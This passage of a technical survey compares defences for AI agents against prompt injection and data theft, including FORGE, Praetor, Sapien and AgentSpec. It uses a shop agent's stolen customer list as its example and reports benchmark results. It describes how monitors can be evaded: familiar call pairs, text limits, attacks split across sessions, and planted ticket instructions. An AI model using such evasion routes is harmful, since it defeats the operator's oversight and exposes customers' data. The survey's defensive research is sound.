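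These rules would also block much of the shop's ordinary work. When a customer asks where an order is, the agent reads the customer's text, looks up the record and replies, so the reply receives both labels. FORGE treats everything in the model's conversation history as something that may have influenced its next message, so the kettle customer's return shipping label would count as sensitive after the bulk query, even though the shipping label contains no records.

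Palumbo and colleagues measured this effect by comparing two policies on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. The information-flow policy blocks consequential actions once an agent has read untrusted content. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the particular action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The researchers ran GPT-4o, an older model, five times through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. All the configurations below also used a simple defence built into AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

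| Additional defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy is the better of the two, with almost the same security and nearly twice as many completed tasks. Compared with selecting tools in advance, it lets through about two thirds fewer attacks but lowers the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 11 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack would do. AgentDojo counts some blocked attempts as successes. When Palumbo and colleagues counted only attacks that had an effect, the attack success rates for FORGE fell to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successes involved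 the agent's final text reply, which FORGE didn't check.

Datalog can also express absence, with a condition such as `not HasApproval(a)`. The engine treats any fact it can't derive as false, which would be risky if an approval had not yet been processed, so FORGE waits until its engine has processed everything in the graph that the action depends on. Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on a group of agents that look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were still correct with FORGE, but the mean time per run rose from 59 to 67 seconds because agents had to request approval and try again.

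Blocking an action can help an agent finish its task if the refusal includes a reason. On a customer-service benchmark with detailed rules for airlines and shops, the average success rate of three models rose with FORGE from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked something. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

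With 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through FORGE's recorders, and it depends on the quality of the rules. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, but they warn that the model may omit or add a condition, so somebody has to review the translation.

### What each language can express

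Heinzl and Nissl also compared 11 formal languages on nine attack patterns and found that none has built-in constructs for all nine. The table shows their findings for five patterns and three kinds of language.

| Pattern | CEP | Metric temporal logic | Datalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered steps with a deadline | Built in | Built in | With timestamps as data |
| Steps linked by a shared value | Built in | Built in | With timestamps as data |
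| Absence with exceptions | Built in | Built in | With timestamps as data |
| A chain of any length within one deadline | No construct | With a recursive extension | With timestamps as data |
| A probability computed from uncertain signs | No construct | No construct | No construct |

The fourth pattern is easy to get wrong. In the example given, a downloaded file starts a program, which starts another, and so on until data leave the machine, all within 72 hours of the download. A rule that restarts the 72 hours at each step would wrongly match a chain with steps at hours 70 and 140. The rule has to keep the download time and check every step against it. The same applies when an agent copies customer records from file to file.

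Heinzl and Nissl disclose that they founded a company that develops a temporal reasoning engine, but they don't rate it in their comparison. They assessed what each language can express, not how fast it runs or how many attacks it catches, and they found no study that compares such languages on the same security records. An ordinary CEP engine is enough for the shop's rule, which has three ordered steps, one shared file name and a deadline. The extra recording needed for a graph and Datalog becomes worthwhile when the shop can't predict how many steps will lie between the data and the email.

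## State machines learned from normal behaviour

The rules described so far require someone to know what an attack looks like or which approvals a risky action needs. Software can build a behaviour profile, which describes permitted sequences, from records of ordinary work without either kind of knowledge. For the shop, this means collecting a few hundred harmless sessions and treating any order of calls that never occurs in them as suspicious.

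### From system calls to tool calls

The idea dates back to 1996, when Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues modelled Unix programs by their system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. The paper defined a program's normal behaviour by short-range patterns in the order of these calls. If a program calls open, read, write and close, a sliding window of three calls gives the sequences open-read-write and read-write-close. A detector can collect such sequences from normal runs and flag a later run that contains others. In the paper's first experiments, this definition of normal was stable during ordinary use and exposed several common intrusions through the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr.

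Learned state machines may not work for agents, because an agent's model makes a new choice at each tool call, whereas a program's code determines which system calls can follow one another. But an agent with few tools and a narrow job may still be quite regular. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) studied public datasets of agent runs and found that knowing the last action removed 51–68% of the uncertainty (entropy) about the next one.

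Arguments are a bigger problem. A list of short sequences leaves them out, so a profile for an agent has to limit them separately.

### How Praetor builds a profile

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, describes Praetor, a gateway that holds each tool call and compares it with a state machine built from harmless traces. Software builds the machine in advance, in four steps:

1. It turns each call into a state made of the tool's name and the names of up to three tools before it. An email sent straight after reading a ticket and an email sent after a customer query are different states.
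2. It records a transition for each pair of consecutive states, together with the arguments of the later call.
3. It deletes rare states, by default those with fewer than three recorded transitions out of them, because so few examples give unreliable limits.
4. It sets limits on the arguments of each remaining transition.

The limits depend on the type of argument. A number must lie between 5% below the smallest value in the traces and 5% above the largest. An argument with fixed options must have a value that appears in the traces. For free text, the software converts every observed value into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and averages these lists. A new text passes if its distance from the average is at most that of the most distant observed text, plus a small margin.

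While the agent works, the gateway stores one current state per session. For each call, it looks up the transition for that state and tool, then checks the arguments. If the transition exists and the arguments fit, the call runs and the session moves to the next state. Otherwise, the gateway blocks the call and the state stays the same, so the agent can try something else. The machine's size hardly affects lookup speed. In Dang's tests, throughput varied by no more than 1.5% between machines of 10 and 10,000 states.

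As published, step 3 deletes too many states. The last call of a task has no outgoing transition, so the rule removes its state. The state before it then has no outgoing transition either, so the rule removes that state too, and so on back to the start, unless the task contains a loop. A working version presumably needs an end marker that counts as one more event.

### Three traces and a blocked call

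Suppose the shop builds a machine from three harmless sessions and skips step 3:

- read_ticket, query_customers, send_email (a reply about an order)
- read_ticket, send_email (a reply that needs no lookup)
- read_ticket, query_customers, write_file (a note for the staff)

| Calls so far | Permitted next call |
|---|---|
| None | read_ticket |
| read_ticket | query_customers or send_email |
| read_ticket, query_customers | send_email or write_file |
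| read_ticket, send_email | None |
| read_ticket, query_customers, send_email | None |
| read_ticket, query_customers, write_file | None |

The theft of the customer list follows permitted transitions at 09:00, 09:01 and 09:02. At 09:20 the agent tries to send an email after write_file. No trace contains that step, so the gateway blocks it without needing a rule about theft. The argument limits could have stopped the attack sooner. If query_customers takes the number of records as an argument and that number was one in both traces, the permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05, and the gateway blocks the bulk query at 09:01.

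It also blocks the manager's export, for the same reasons. The shop could add several such exports to its traces, but then an email after write_file would become normal and the permitted number of records would rise to cover the whole customer list. Only the recipient's address would then distinguish the theft from the export. Praetor keeps separate limits for each transition, so the limit on addresses after write_file would be based only on the exports, which all go to the printing firm's address.

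### How Praetor performed

Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated agent jobs with standard attacks. Three of the five scenarios he used are structured work: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. The table gives attack success rates for these three, with 1,000 attempts per kind of attack in each scenario. Aegis, a per-call scanner, looks for suspicious patterns and unusual event frequencies but ignores the order of calls in a session.

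| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Praetor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Indirect injection | 78.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Multi-step exfiltration | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Overall | 79.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Two thirds of the gap between Aegis and Praetor comes from multi-step exfiltration, where order should matter most. The two perform equally on direct injection. However, a plain list of permitted tools would provide part of the gain without a state machine. In the customer-service scenario, it would have stopped the 42% of exfiltration attempts that ended with a tool the agent never uses. The share was 28% in database administration and 15% in operating-system automation.

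Across all five scenarios, 5.6% of attacks succeeded against Praetor. In the two extra scenarios, which are more open-ended, the rate was 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent. Dang gives no Aegis figures for these two, so only Praetor's 2.2% on the other three can be fairly compared with Aegis's 12.8%. For an agent whose work varies as much as a researcher's, a learned profile may be no better than a good scanner.

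Praetor interfered little with harmless work. Of 100 harmless tasks kept out of the training data, 2 failed because Praetor blocked a call they needed (95% interval 0.2–7.0%). With ten times as many traces, the failure rate fell to 0.2%. For an agent with ten tools, Praetor added a median delay of 2.2 milliseconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for Aegis.

These are one researcher's results, including the measurement of Aegis, whose developers had reported almost complete blocking on their own tests. The harmless traces also came from a different benchmark than the attacks, ToolBench, so the attacks probably stand out more than they would in one company's log.

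### What the argument limits contribute

To test how well checking order alone stops attacks, Dang joined exfiltration steps to the beginnings of harmless sessions, producing 1,000 attack sequences. Only 14 followed the permitted order. When a real agent ran those 14, the argument limits blocked the harmful calls and none succeeded. With only 14 cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 0 to 23.2%.

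Switching off the check on free text raised the success rate of tool poisoning from 3.0% to 18.5%. The check is also the weakest part of the design. In a separate test, 18% of 500 malicious text values stayed within the learned limits. To fix this, Dang requires sensitive arguments, such as file paths and queries, to exactly match a value from the traces. This reduced the evasion rate to 0.4%, assuming that somebody has listed every sensitive argument. The rate is still 18% for any argument missing from the list.

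Exact matching suits arguments that take few values. For example, the shop's maintenance agent may read the same six configuration files every week. But the support agent writes to new customers all day, so an exact match on the recipient would block most of its replies. An ordinary reply is legitimate because it goes to the person who wrote the ticket. Praetor's limits can't check this because it involves a relation between two calls, and they compare an argument only with its own past values.

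Attackers who know the profile do only slightly better against it. In Dang's tests, 0.8% of attacks succeeded when a simulated attacker was given 90% of the harmless traces, and 1.2% succeeded when the attacker could test calls against the gateway beforehand.

### Beyond the last four calls

A Praetor state consists of the current tool and the three before it, so the verdict on the next call depends on the last four calls. If the agent queries the customer database and then makes four other calls, the query no longer affects the verdict on the next call, but the attack machine for the customer list stays in its Read state no matter how many calls follow.

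Loops also lose information about how many times a call repeats. If the harmless traces contain five customer lookups in a row, the fifth leads from a state back to itself, and the machine then permits any number of lookups. Dang suggests adding limits on call rates and a check for unusual volumes. A counter like those used for spending caps would also work.

A longer context costs more false alarms, because it splits the same traces among more states and leaves fewer examples of each.

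| Earlier tools in each state | Targeted sequence attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | not given |
| 2 | 45% | not given |
| 3 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | not given | 3.2% |
| 5 | not given | 7.1% |

Each attack in this test consists of three valid steps and a harmful one. Aegis let 75% of these attacks through. A context of three tools covers such an attack completely, so the 0% result is weak evidence about attacks with more work between their steps. Dang notes that the best context length depends on the agent.

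### Small machines and graded scores

At the other extreme, Cho and colleagues kept only the last action. Their machines have one state per kind of action plus a start state, which gave 7 to 43 states on each of the twelve datasets, compared with 450 in Praetor's customer-service machine. They built the machines mainly to predict an agent's next step and whether it would fail its task, not to detect attacks, and they used both failed and successful runs.

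The small machines still capture a lot about the order of steps. On the eight datasets of real, labelled runs, they rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose steps had been shuffled. But whether a run fits the machine does not predict whether the run fails. The AUROC, the chance of scoring a random failed run above a random successful one, was about 0.50, no better than guessing. Almost all runs fit, and the failed ones mostly use the same transitions as the successful ones.

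Better predictions came from how a run moves through the machine. Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of each action *a* in state *q* from counts C:

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (N(q) + k)

where N(q) is the number of actions recorded in that state and *k* is the number of possible actions. The surprise of a step is −log₂ P. Suppose the shop's agent has four tools and has read 100 tickets, following 90 with a customer query and 10 with an email. A query then has a probability of 91/104 and a surprise of 0.2 bits. Writing a file, which has never happened at that point, has a probability of 1/104 and a surprise of 6.7 bits. Praetor would simply block it. A graded score lets the defender set a threshold, or add up mild oddities over a session.

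A classifier given these surprise scores, along with features such as error rates and time spent in each state, predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94. On ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels, it reached 0.894. However, the classifier learned from runs labelled safe or unsafe, so a defender with only harmless traces couldn't train it.

Predictions during a run were much weaker. About a third of the way through a run, a simple monitor for the coding agent SWE-agent had an F1 score of 0.904 and an AUROC of about 0.66. Because 84% of those runs fail, predicting failure for every run would give a higher F1 score, 0.914. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that the state machine can accept an attack that uses only familiar pairs of calls.

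### Relations between steps

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns some of the relations that Praetor's limits leave out. It arranges tools in levels, puts interchangeable tools on the same level, and splits each run into short units that pass down through the levels. This design accounts for steps that can happen in any order. For example, an agent at a clinic may look up orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the reverse. A state machine that records exact order needs examples of both, and three independent lookups have six possible orders.

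A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For instance, it combines runs in which knee pain or arm pain led to orthopaedics into one rule. If a patient with foot pain is sent to an ear, nose and throat specialist, the order of calls is normal but the condition is not met. A similar rule for the shop might require replies to go to the address on the ticket.

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, one at a clinic and one that files purchase requests. Some of the abnormal runs are mistakes rather than attacks. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, adding the learned rules raised the F1 score from 0.850 to 0.965 for the clinic and from 0.842 to 0.932 for purchasing. The rules helped most with clinic runs whose steps came in a familiar order but had the wrong content, where detection rose from 113 to 148 of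 150. The published rates imply false alarms on roughly 3% of normal runs at the clinic and 7% in purchasing.

At a technology company, testers also tampered with the order of steps in an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 such cases, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often it flagged that agent's normal runs.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) adds limits that a person can read and edit. It combines a graph of permitted call orders with text patterns for arguments and ranges for properties such as time of day, input length and processing time. One learned rule lets a research agent read only text files in certain folders between 07:33 and 20:25.

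Abaev and colleagues learned the rules for two applications from 60 harmless runs each, then tested each with 40 more harmless runs and 10 violations. AgentGuardian missed 2 of the 20 violations and rejected 8 of the 80 harmless runs. It also flagged 6 harmless requests for which the agent's own model had invented a file name or chosen an irrelevant tool. Abaev and colleagues count these separately because the agent had made a mistake, but users would still have had trouble with 14 of the 80 legitimate requests. The violations are also a weak test of security because several are malformed inputs, such as an email address with two @ signs, which ordinary input checks would catch.

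The paper's most useful finding may be about sample size. For one tool, the software produced a text pattern that accepted anything when it learned from 10 runs, and the pattern became restrictive only with 60. A profile learned from too few runs both blocks harmless sequences of tool calls it hasn't seen and permits harmful arguments.

### Learning from attacks as well

*AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also learns from attacks. It checks only actions with outside effects, such as sending money. For each one, it records every earlier retrieval call and whether each argument came from the user's request or from retrieved content. It allows a path that occurs only in harmless traces and blocks one that occurs only in attacks. If a path occurs in both or in neither, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request. That model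 isn't given retrieved content, so instructions planted there can't reach it.

The training set contained 1,455 harmless traces and 5,278 attacks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Even after the system had learned them all, the paths alone left 23% to 70% of traces undecided, depending on the type of work. Many of these attacks use the same calls and data sources as legitimate tasks, as with the shop's export and theft.

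| Share of traces learned | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.55% | 7.49% |
| 90% | 92.11% | 8.87% |
| 100% | 94.61% | 9.46% |

The results in all three rows are inflated because Sequeira and colleagues tested the system each time on the full set, including the traces it had learned. If the learned traces did as well in the first two tests as in the last, only about 65–70% of unfamiliar harmless runs were allowed through. Attack success rises slightly with more training because some paths that had looked purely malicious turn out to have legitimate uses, so the language model has to judge the runs that follow them. The language model alone let through 19.00% of attacks, and adding the learned paths roughly halves that rate.

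On the AgentDojo benchmark, Agent-Sentry reduced the attack success rate from 47.69% to 3.70%. Task completion fell only from 77.32% to 76.30%, but the mean time per task nearly doubled to 7.89 seconds. Agent-Sentry's training traces derive partly from AgentDojo, so the benchmark didn't test it on unfamiliar work either. Sequeira and colleagues also assume that the user is trustworthy, which is a problem for the shop because its support agent takes instructions from tickets, including one written by the thief.

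### Clean traces and changing work

If the training traces contain an attack, the profile may treat it as normal work. Praetor deletes rare states, but this offers little protection because three occurrences are enough to keep a state. Dang's guarantees don't cover contaminated traces, and he advises operators to record the traces in a closed test environment with prepared requests. Abaev and colleagues also assume a clean recording phase, with rare inputs removed by a frequency threshold or by hand.

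Prepared requests have a weakness too, since real customers ask for things nobody prepared. In early work on system calls, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, 1998) collected normal behaviour both by deliberately exercising as many uses of a program as possible and by recording it in live use. The shop could start with prepared sessions, then run the profile in alert-only mode for some weeks and have someone review what it flags.

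Even a clean profile becomes outdated when the agent's work changes. When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools at random, the old profile broke 24.0% of harmless tasks. After people approved 350 new sequences and the software rebuilt the affected parts of the machine, the rate fell to 3.8%, still nearly twice the original. Updating the software that converts text into numbers invalidates all the stored text limits.

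Changing the language model may be less disruptive than changing the tools. Cho and colleagues built one machine from the runs of four models on the same customer-service tasks, and it fitted every model's runs perfectly. But changing the model can still affect the arguments passed to tools. When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the number of harmless requests that went wrong because of the model's own errors rose from 6 to 37.

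A monitor can delay an unfamiliar call instead of blocking it. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built a Linux kernel extension that slowed a program down when its system calls looked unusual. An agent's gateway could hold an unfamiliar email for ten minutes, which does little harm to a reply and gives someone time to check it.

The reviewer also decides what the profile will permit next. Dang estimates that the 350 approvals take 8.75 hours of work, or 90 seconds each. If a hurried reviewer mistakes the theft for another catalogue export and approves it, the next nightly update adds that sequence to the profile as normal behaviour.

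## Rules written for one task before it starts

A general-purpose assistant may book travel and sort invoices on the same day, so it has no single normal workflow from which to learn a profile. This variety is also a problem for fixed rules. The assistant has to call send_money when the user asks it to refund a payment, but the same call is probably theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A rule that covers every task must either permit the call during the summary or forbid it during the refund.

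### A policy for each request

The alternative is to write a new policy for each task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed having a language model write the policy before the agent starts. The paper's system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as folder names. Conseca withholds the contents of emails and files from the model, so instructions planted there can't change the policy. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy. If the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow mail only to company addresses and forbid deleting anything.

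In a small test with 20 office tasks, the agent completed 14.0 on average with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, but that policy didn't stop inappropriate actions. When Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested.

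Conseca's rules cover single calls and stay the same throughout the task. For the refund, no such rule can name the recipient, because the agent learns who it is only by reading the transaction history. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets a model propose new rules as tool results arrive. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checks whether the new rules permit any call the old ones didn't. If they do, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, about 6% of updates needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, planted text can reach the model that proposes the updates, and the protection then depends on whoever approves them.

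### How Sapien follows a refund

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy that can use what the agent learns without anyone rewriting it. In their system, from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a separate model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation. It writes a regular expression over tool calls, which is a compact description of the permitted sequences. A simplified policy for the refund could be:

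```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount    = PREDICATE(received_last_week))
```

The dot means "then", and `@past` stores the first call and its result under the name "past". The same model writes each predicate as a short Python function that compares a proposed argument with the stored result.

Sapien compiles the expression into a nondeterministic finite automaton, a state machine that can follow several paths at once. Two paths can reach the same state with different stored values, so the engine tracks configurations (q, ρ), each pairing a state q with the values ρ stored along the path to it.

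The refund begins in the configuration (Start, nothing stored). Sapien would deny a payment at this point, because Start has no transition for send_money. Once the agent has read the transactions, the configuration is (Listed, past = the transactions). If Ana sent £40 last Tuesday, a payment of £40 to Ana passes both predicates and leads to the state Paid. A payment to somebody who sent nothing fails the first predicate. Sapien would also deny a second payment to Ana, because Paid has no outgoing transitions.

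The shop's attack machine also used variables and guards, but a person wrote it to cover every session, whereas the model writes this policy for one request. How well the policy works depends on whether the model gets the details right. The simplified version above checks the two arguments separately, so if Ben sent £500 in the same week, it would also permit a payment of £500 to Ana.

### Subtasks in any order

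Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward an invoice from a supplier called Acme and to answer Bob's question. Each subtask is a search followed by an action, and the agent may interleave the steps of the two subtasks. Two such subtasks have 6 valid orders, and three have 90. Sapien's shuffle operator, written ||, covers all of these orders in one expression while keeping the steps within each subtask in order.

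Both subtasks start with a search of the inbox, and the policy doesn't specify the search terms because the agent could phrase them in many ways. The first search could belong to either subtask, so the engine keeps both possibilities.

| Call | Configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | A: this is the invoice search. B: this is the search for Bob's question. |
| Search for "Acme" | A: the invoice is in the first result and Bob's question in the second. B: the reverse. |
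| Forward the invoice | Only B, because the first result contains no Acme invoice |
| Reply to Bob | B, with both subtasks finished |

The expression stays short, but the automaton needs a state for every combination of progress across the subtasks. With three states per subtask, two subtasks need 9 states and three need 27.

### Steps that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" with a link to a web page, can't be translated into rules in advance. Tsai and Bagdasarian call such requests a fundamental limitation of Conseca. Sapien permits the agent to fetch the page and leaves a hole in the policy for everything after that. Once the page arrives, the policy model treats its text as a new instruction and writes a sub-policy to fill the hole. If the page lists the invoice and Bob's question, the sub-policy permits one forwarded email and one reply.

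This lets outside content reach the policy model, which the design otherwise prevents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to the page, and that anyone able to edit it could simply add a malicious task. Delegating this way is reasonable for a private list but riskier for an inbox that strangers can write to.

Ordinary code cannot check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, a policy can send a language model a yes/no question with only the texts it needs to compare. Planted text may still produce a wrong "yes", but the limits on the recipient and the number of emails still apply.

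### What a hijacked agent could still do

Most tests of agent defences plant malicious instructions and count how often the attack succeeds, so a model that ignores the instructions makes any defence look better. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed the attacker already controls the agent and asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. They also assumed every yes/no check passes and that a hole filled from attacker-controlled text permits everything. For each attack, they checked whether the policy forbids a necessary tool, replayed the known attack if there was one, and had a model search for a permitted route. They settled the remaining cases by hand.

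The table compares Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task. It gives the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out, with 949 attacks per model on AgentDojo and 40 on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks.

| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, tool list | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
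| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

Sapien's best and worst Toolathlon results differ by only nine attacks. A larger run with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 212 attacks gave 64.6% for Sapien and 32.4% for the tool list. These figures can't be compared with the attack success rates of Praetor or other defences, because the tests of those defences didn't assume a fully hijacked agent.

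On AgentDojo, the simple tool list blocks most of the attacks because they need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon's tasks take dozens of steps and draw on 32 applications with more than 600 tools, so a policy has to permit more. But the choice of attacks probably matters at least as much as task length. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote attack goals that use each task's own tools and data. In one, the attacker wants a rejected job candidate to appear as a "strong hire" in a summary that the task requires the agent to write. The harmful run makes the same tool calls as the proper one and differs only in the text.

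Cases of this kind, where the harm depends on meaning, account for 82.1% of the attacks that remained possible on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. The other 16% on Toolathlon came from policies that were looser than necessary, such as ones that fixed a file's folder but not its name. On AgentDojo, most of the rest came from leaving read-only tools unrestricted.

Agents using Sapien completed slightly fewer tasks than agents with no policy: 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and 43 instead of 45 out of 80 runs on a sample of Toolathlon tasks. The failures often came from policies that included incorrect details about data missing from the policy model's input. One policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury".

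The delay is a bigger drawback. Writing a policy took 43–100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, where a whole task averaged 12–62 seconds without one. On the full Toolathlon set, the mean time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. The increase would have been larger, but agents also needed fewer steps, perhaps because Sapien shows them the policy.

### What the policy takes for granted

A policy can only be as precise as the request. "Handle my inbox" produces a broad policy, and if two people called Bob have written, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

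The request must also come from someone entitled to make it. If the shop's standing request is to answer the person who wrote each ticket, the policy can limit the database query to that person's record, which stops the theft at 09:01. A separate request from the manager permits the export. If the shop instead passes the ticket's text to Sapien as the request, the thief effectively decides what the policy allows.

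The model that writes the policy can also make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that its policy generator is safe, and the objection applies to Sapien too. Isolation keeps planted text away from the model but doesn't make its translation correct. In one AgentDojo policy, the model got a parameter's name wrong, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Checking the policy against the tool's definition would have caught the error.

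*ActGov* (2026) describes a broader check, in which a model drafts rules and then revises them using recorded runs. It loosens rules that would block harmless runs and adds rules to stop attacks that succeeded. This should work well for rules that a company reuses, but a model writing a policy for a single new request has no earlier runs of that task to use.

Sapien also trusts the tool documentation. The policy model reads it, so a deceptive description could mislead the model directly. *ToolGuardian* (2026) proposes vetting each tool before agents may use it and then authorising calls according to the task. Its evaluation is small, with 16 tools and 20 scenarios for the second stage.

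Finally, every effect has to pass through the monitor. Like FORGE, Sapien doesn't check the agent's written answer to the user. In AgentDojo, 36% of the attacks that remained possible share one goal, which only requires the agent to output a certain sentence. A tool that runs arbitrary code is as hard to check as the shop's shell was. For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues therefore disabled a general Python tool for every agent and made Sapien's policies restrict terminal commands.

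### Rules written by hand

A fixed rule can avoid the refund dilemma by asking a person. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One example rule is triggered by a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. Nobody has to generate a policy for each task, and each check took under 3 milliseconds on average in the code and robot tests. But with the example rule, the user has to confirm every refund to someone outside the family, including ones they just requested.

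The rules did well on the risks they were written for. In a test with an agent that writes and runs Python, they flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90%, which matches their table if you leave out two categories whose programs did not contain the intended flaw. Of the 333 flagged programs, 58 were harmless, and reviewers let them run.

With the rules in place, a household robot agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, while its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation. However, Wang and colleagues based the rules for code on the benchmark's own descriptions of each risk and took the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios, so the results don't show how the rules would handle unforeseen risks.

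Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. These rules stopped 87.3% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, they report 95.56% as both the precision and the share of risky cases stopped, but the second figure conflicts with their reported recall of 70.96%. Some rules were too broad or too narrow. One rule against harmful spills banned all pouring, even watering a plant, while some rules for sensitive files covered only the files named in the examples.

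### Following a company's procedure

A customer-service agent may get a task wrong by skipping a step, such as checking a customer's identity, even if every call it makes is permitted. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this with a graph of the whole procedure. A model converts a company's written policy into the graph once, and the company reuses it for every conversation. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model finds the first step in the graph that the conversation hasn't completed and advises the agent to do it next. Software stores the conversation's position in the graph between messages.

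Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with GPT-5.4 in three simulated customer-service settings. The last two columns give the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts.

| Setting | Requirements that depend on order | Without guidance | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 61.4% |

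The telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, guide the customer through a repair and check the result, so it benefits most from tracking its place in the procedure. The difference for retail could be due to chance.

A further test on 40 telecom tasks separates the effect of the graph from the effect of adding a second model. Without guidance, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 25.0% of the tasks. This rose to 35.0% when the second model worked from the policy's text, and to 67.5% when it worked from the graph. When the agent itself had the graph and there was no second model, the figure was 32.5%. This is good evidence that an explicit record of progress helps with ordered procedures, although the test measures correct service rather than resistance to attack.

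An agent can reach the correct outcome while skipping required steps. With PolicyGuide, 142 of 160 telecom runs ended correctly, but only 90 of those also followed the required procedure. Without guidance, 79 runs ended correctly, and 28 of those followed the procedure.

In the only test with hostile users, customers made false claims to obtain airline changes they weren't entitled to. They succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide (about 7 of 80) and 20.0% without it (about 16 of 80). Conversations took more than five times as long with PolicyGuide, and the second model cost $0.34–$0.56 per conversation.

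PolicyGuide's control over the agent is also only advisory. It intercepts an unauthorised change and explains what is missing, but the agent can ignore the advice and make the change anyway. A company that needs to contain a hijacked agent would therefore have to add a monitor that enforces its decisions, as Sapien does.

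## Attacks spread over several sessions or agents

Sapien writes a new policy for each request, and the shop's attack machine restarts with each ticket. An attack split across two tickets can therefore get past both defenses. For example, a ticket on Monday could lead the shop's agent to retrieve all customer records and save them as customers.csv. On Thursday, a second ticket from a different account could lead it to send that file to an outside address.

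| Session | Events | State after each event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's ticket | other, bulk read, sensitive write | Start, Read, Saved |
| Thursday's ticket | other, outside send | Start, Start |

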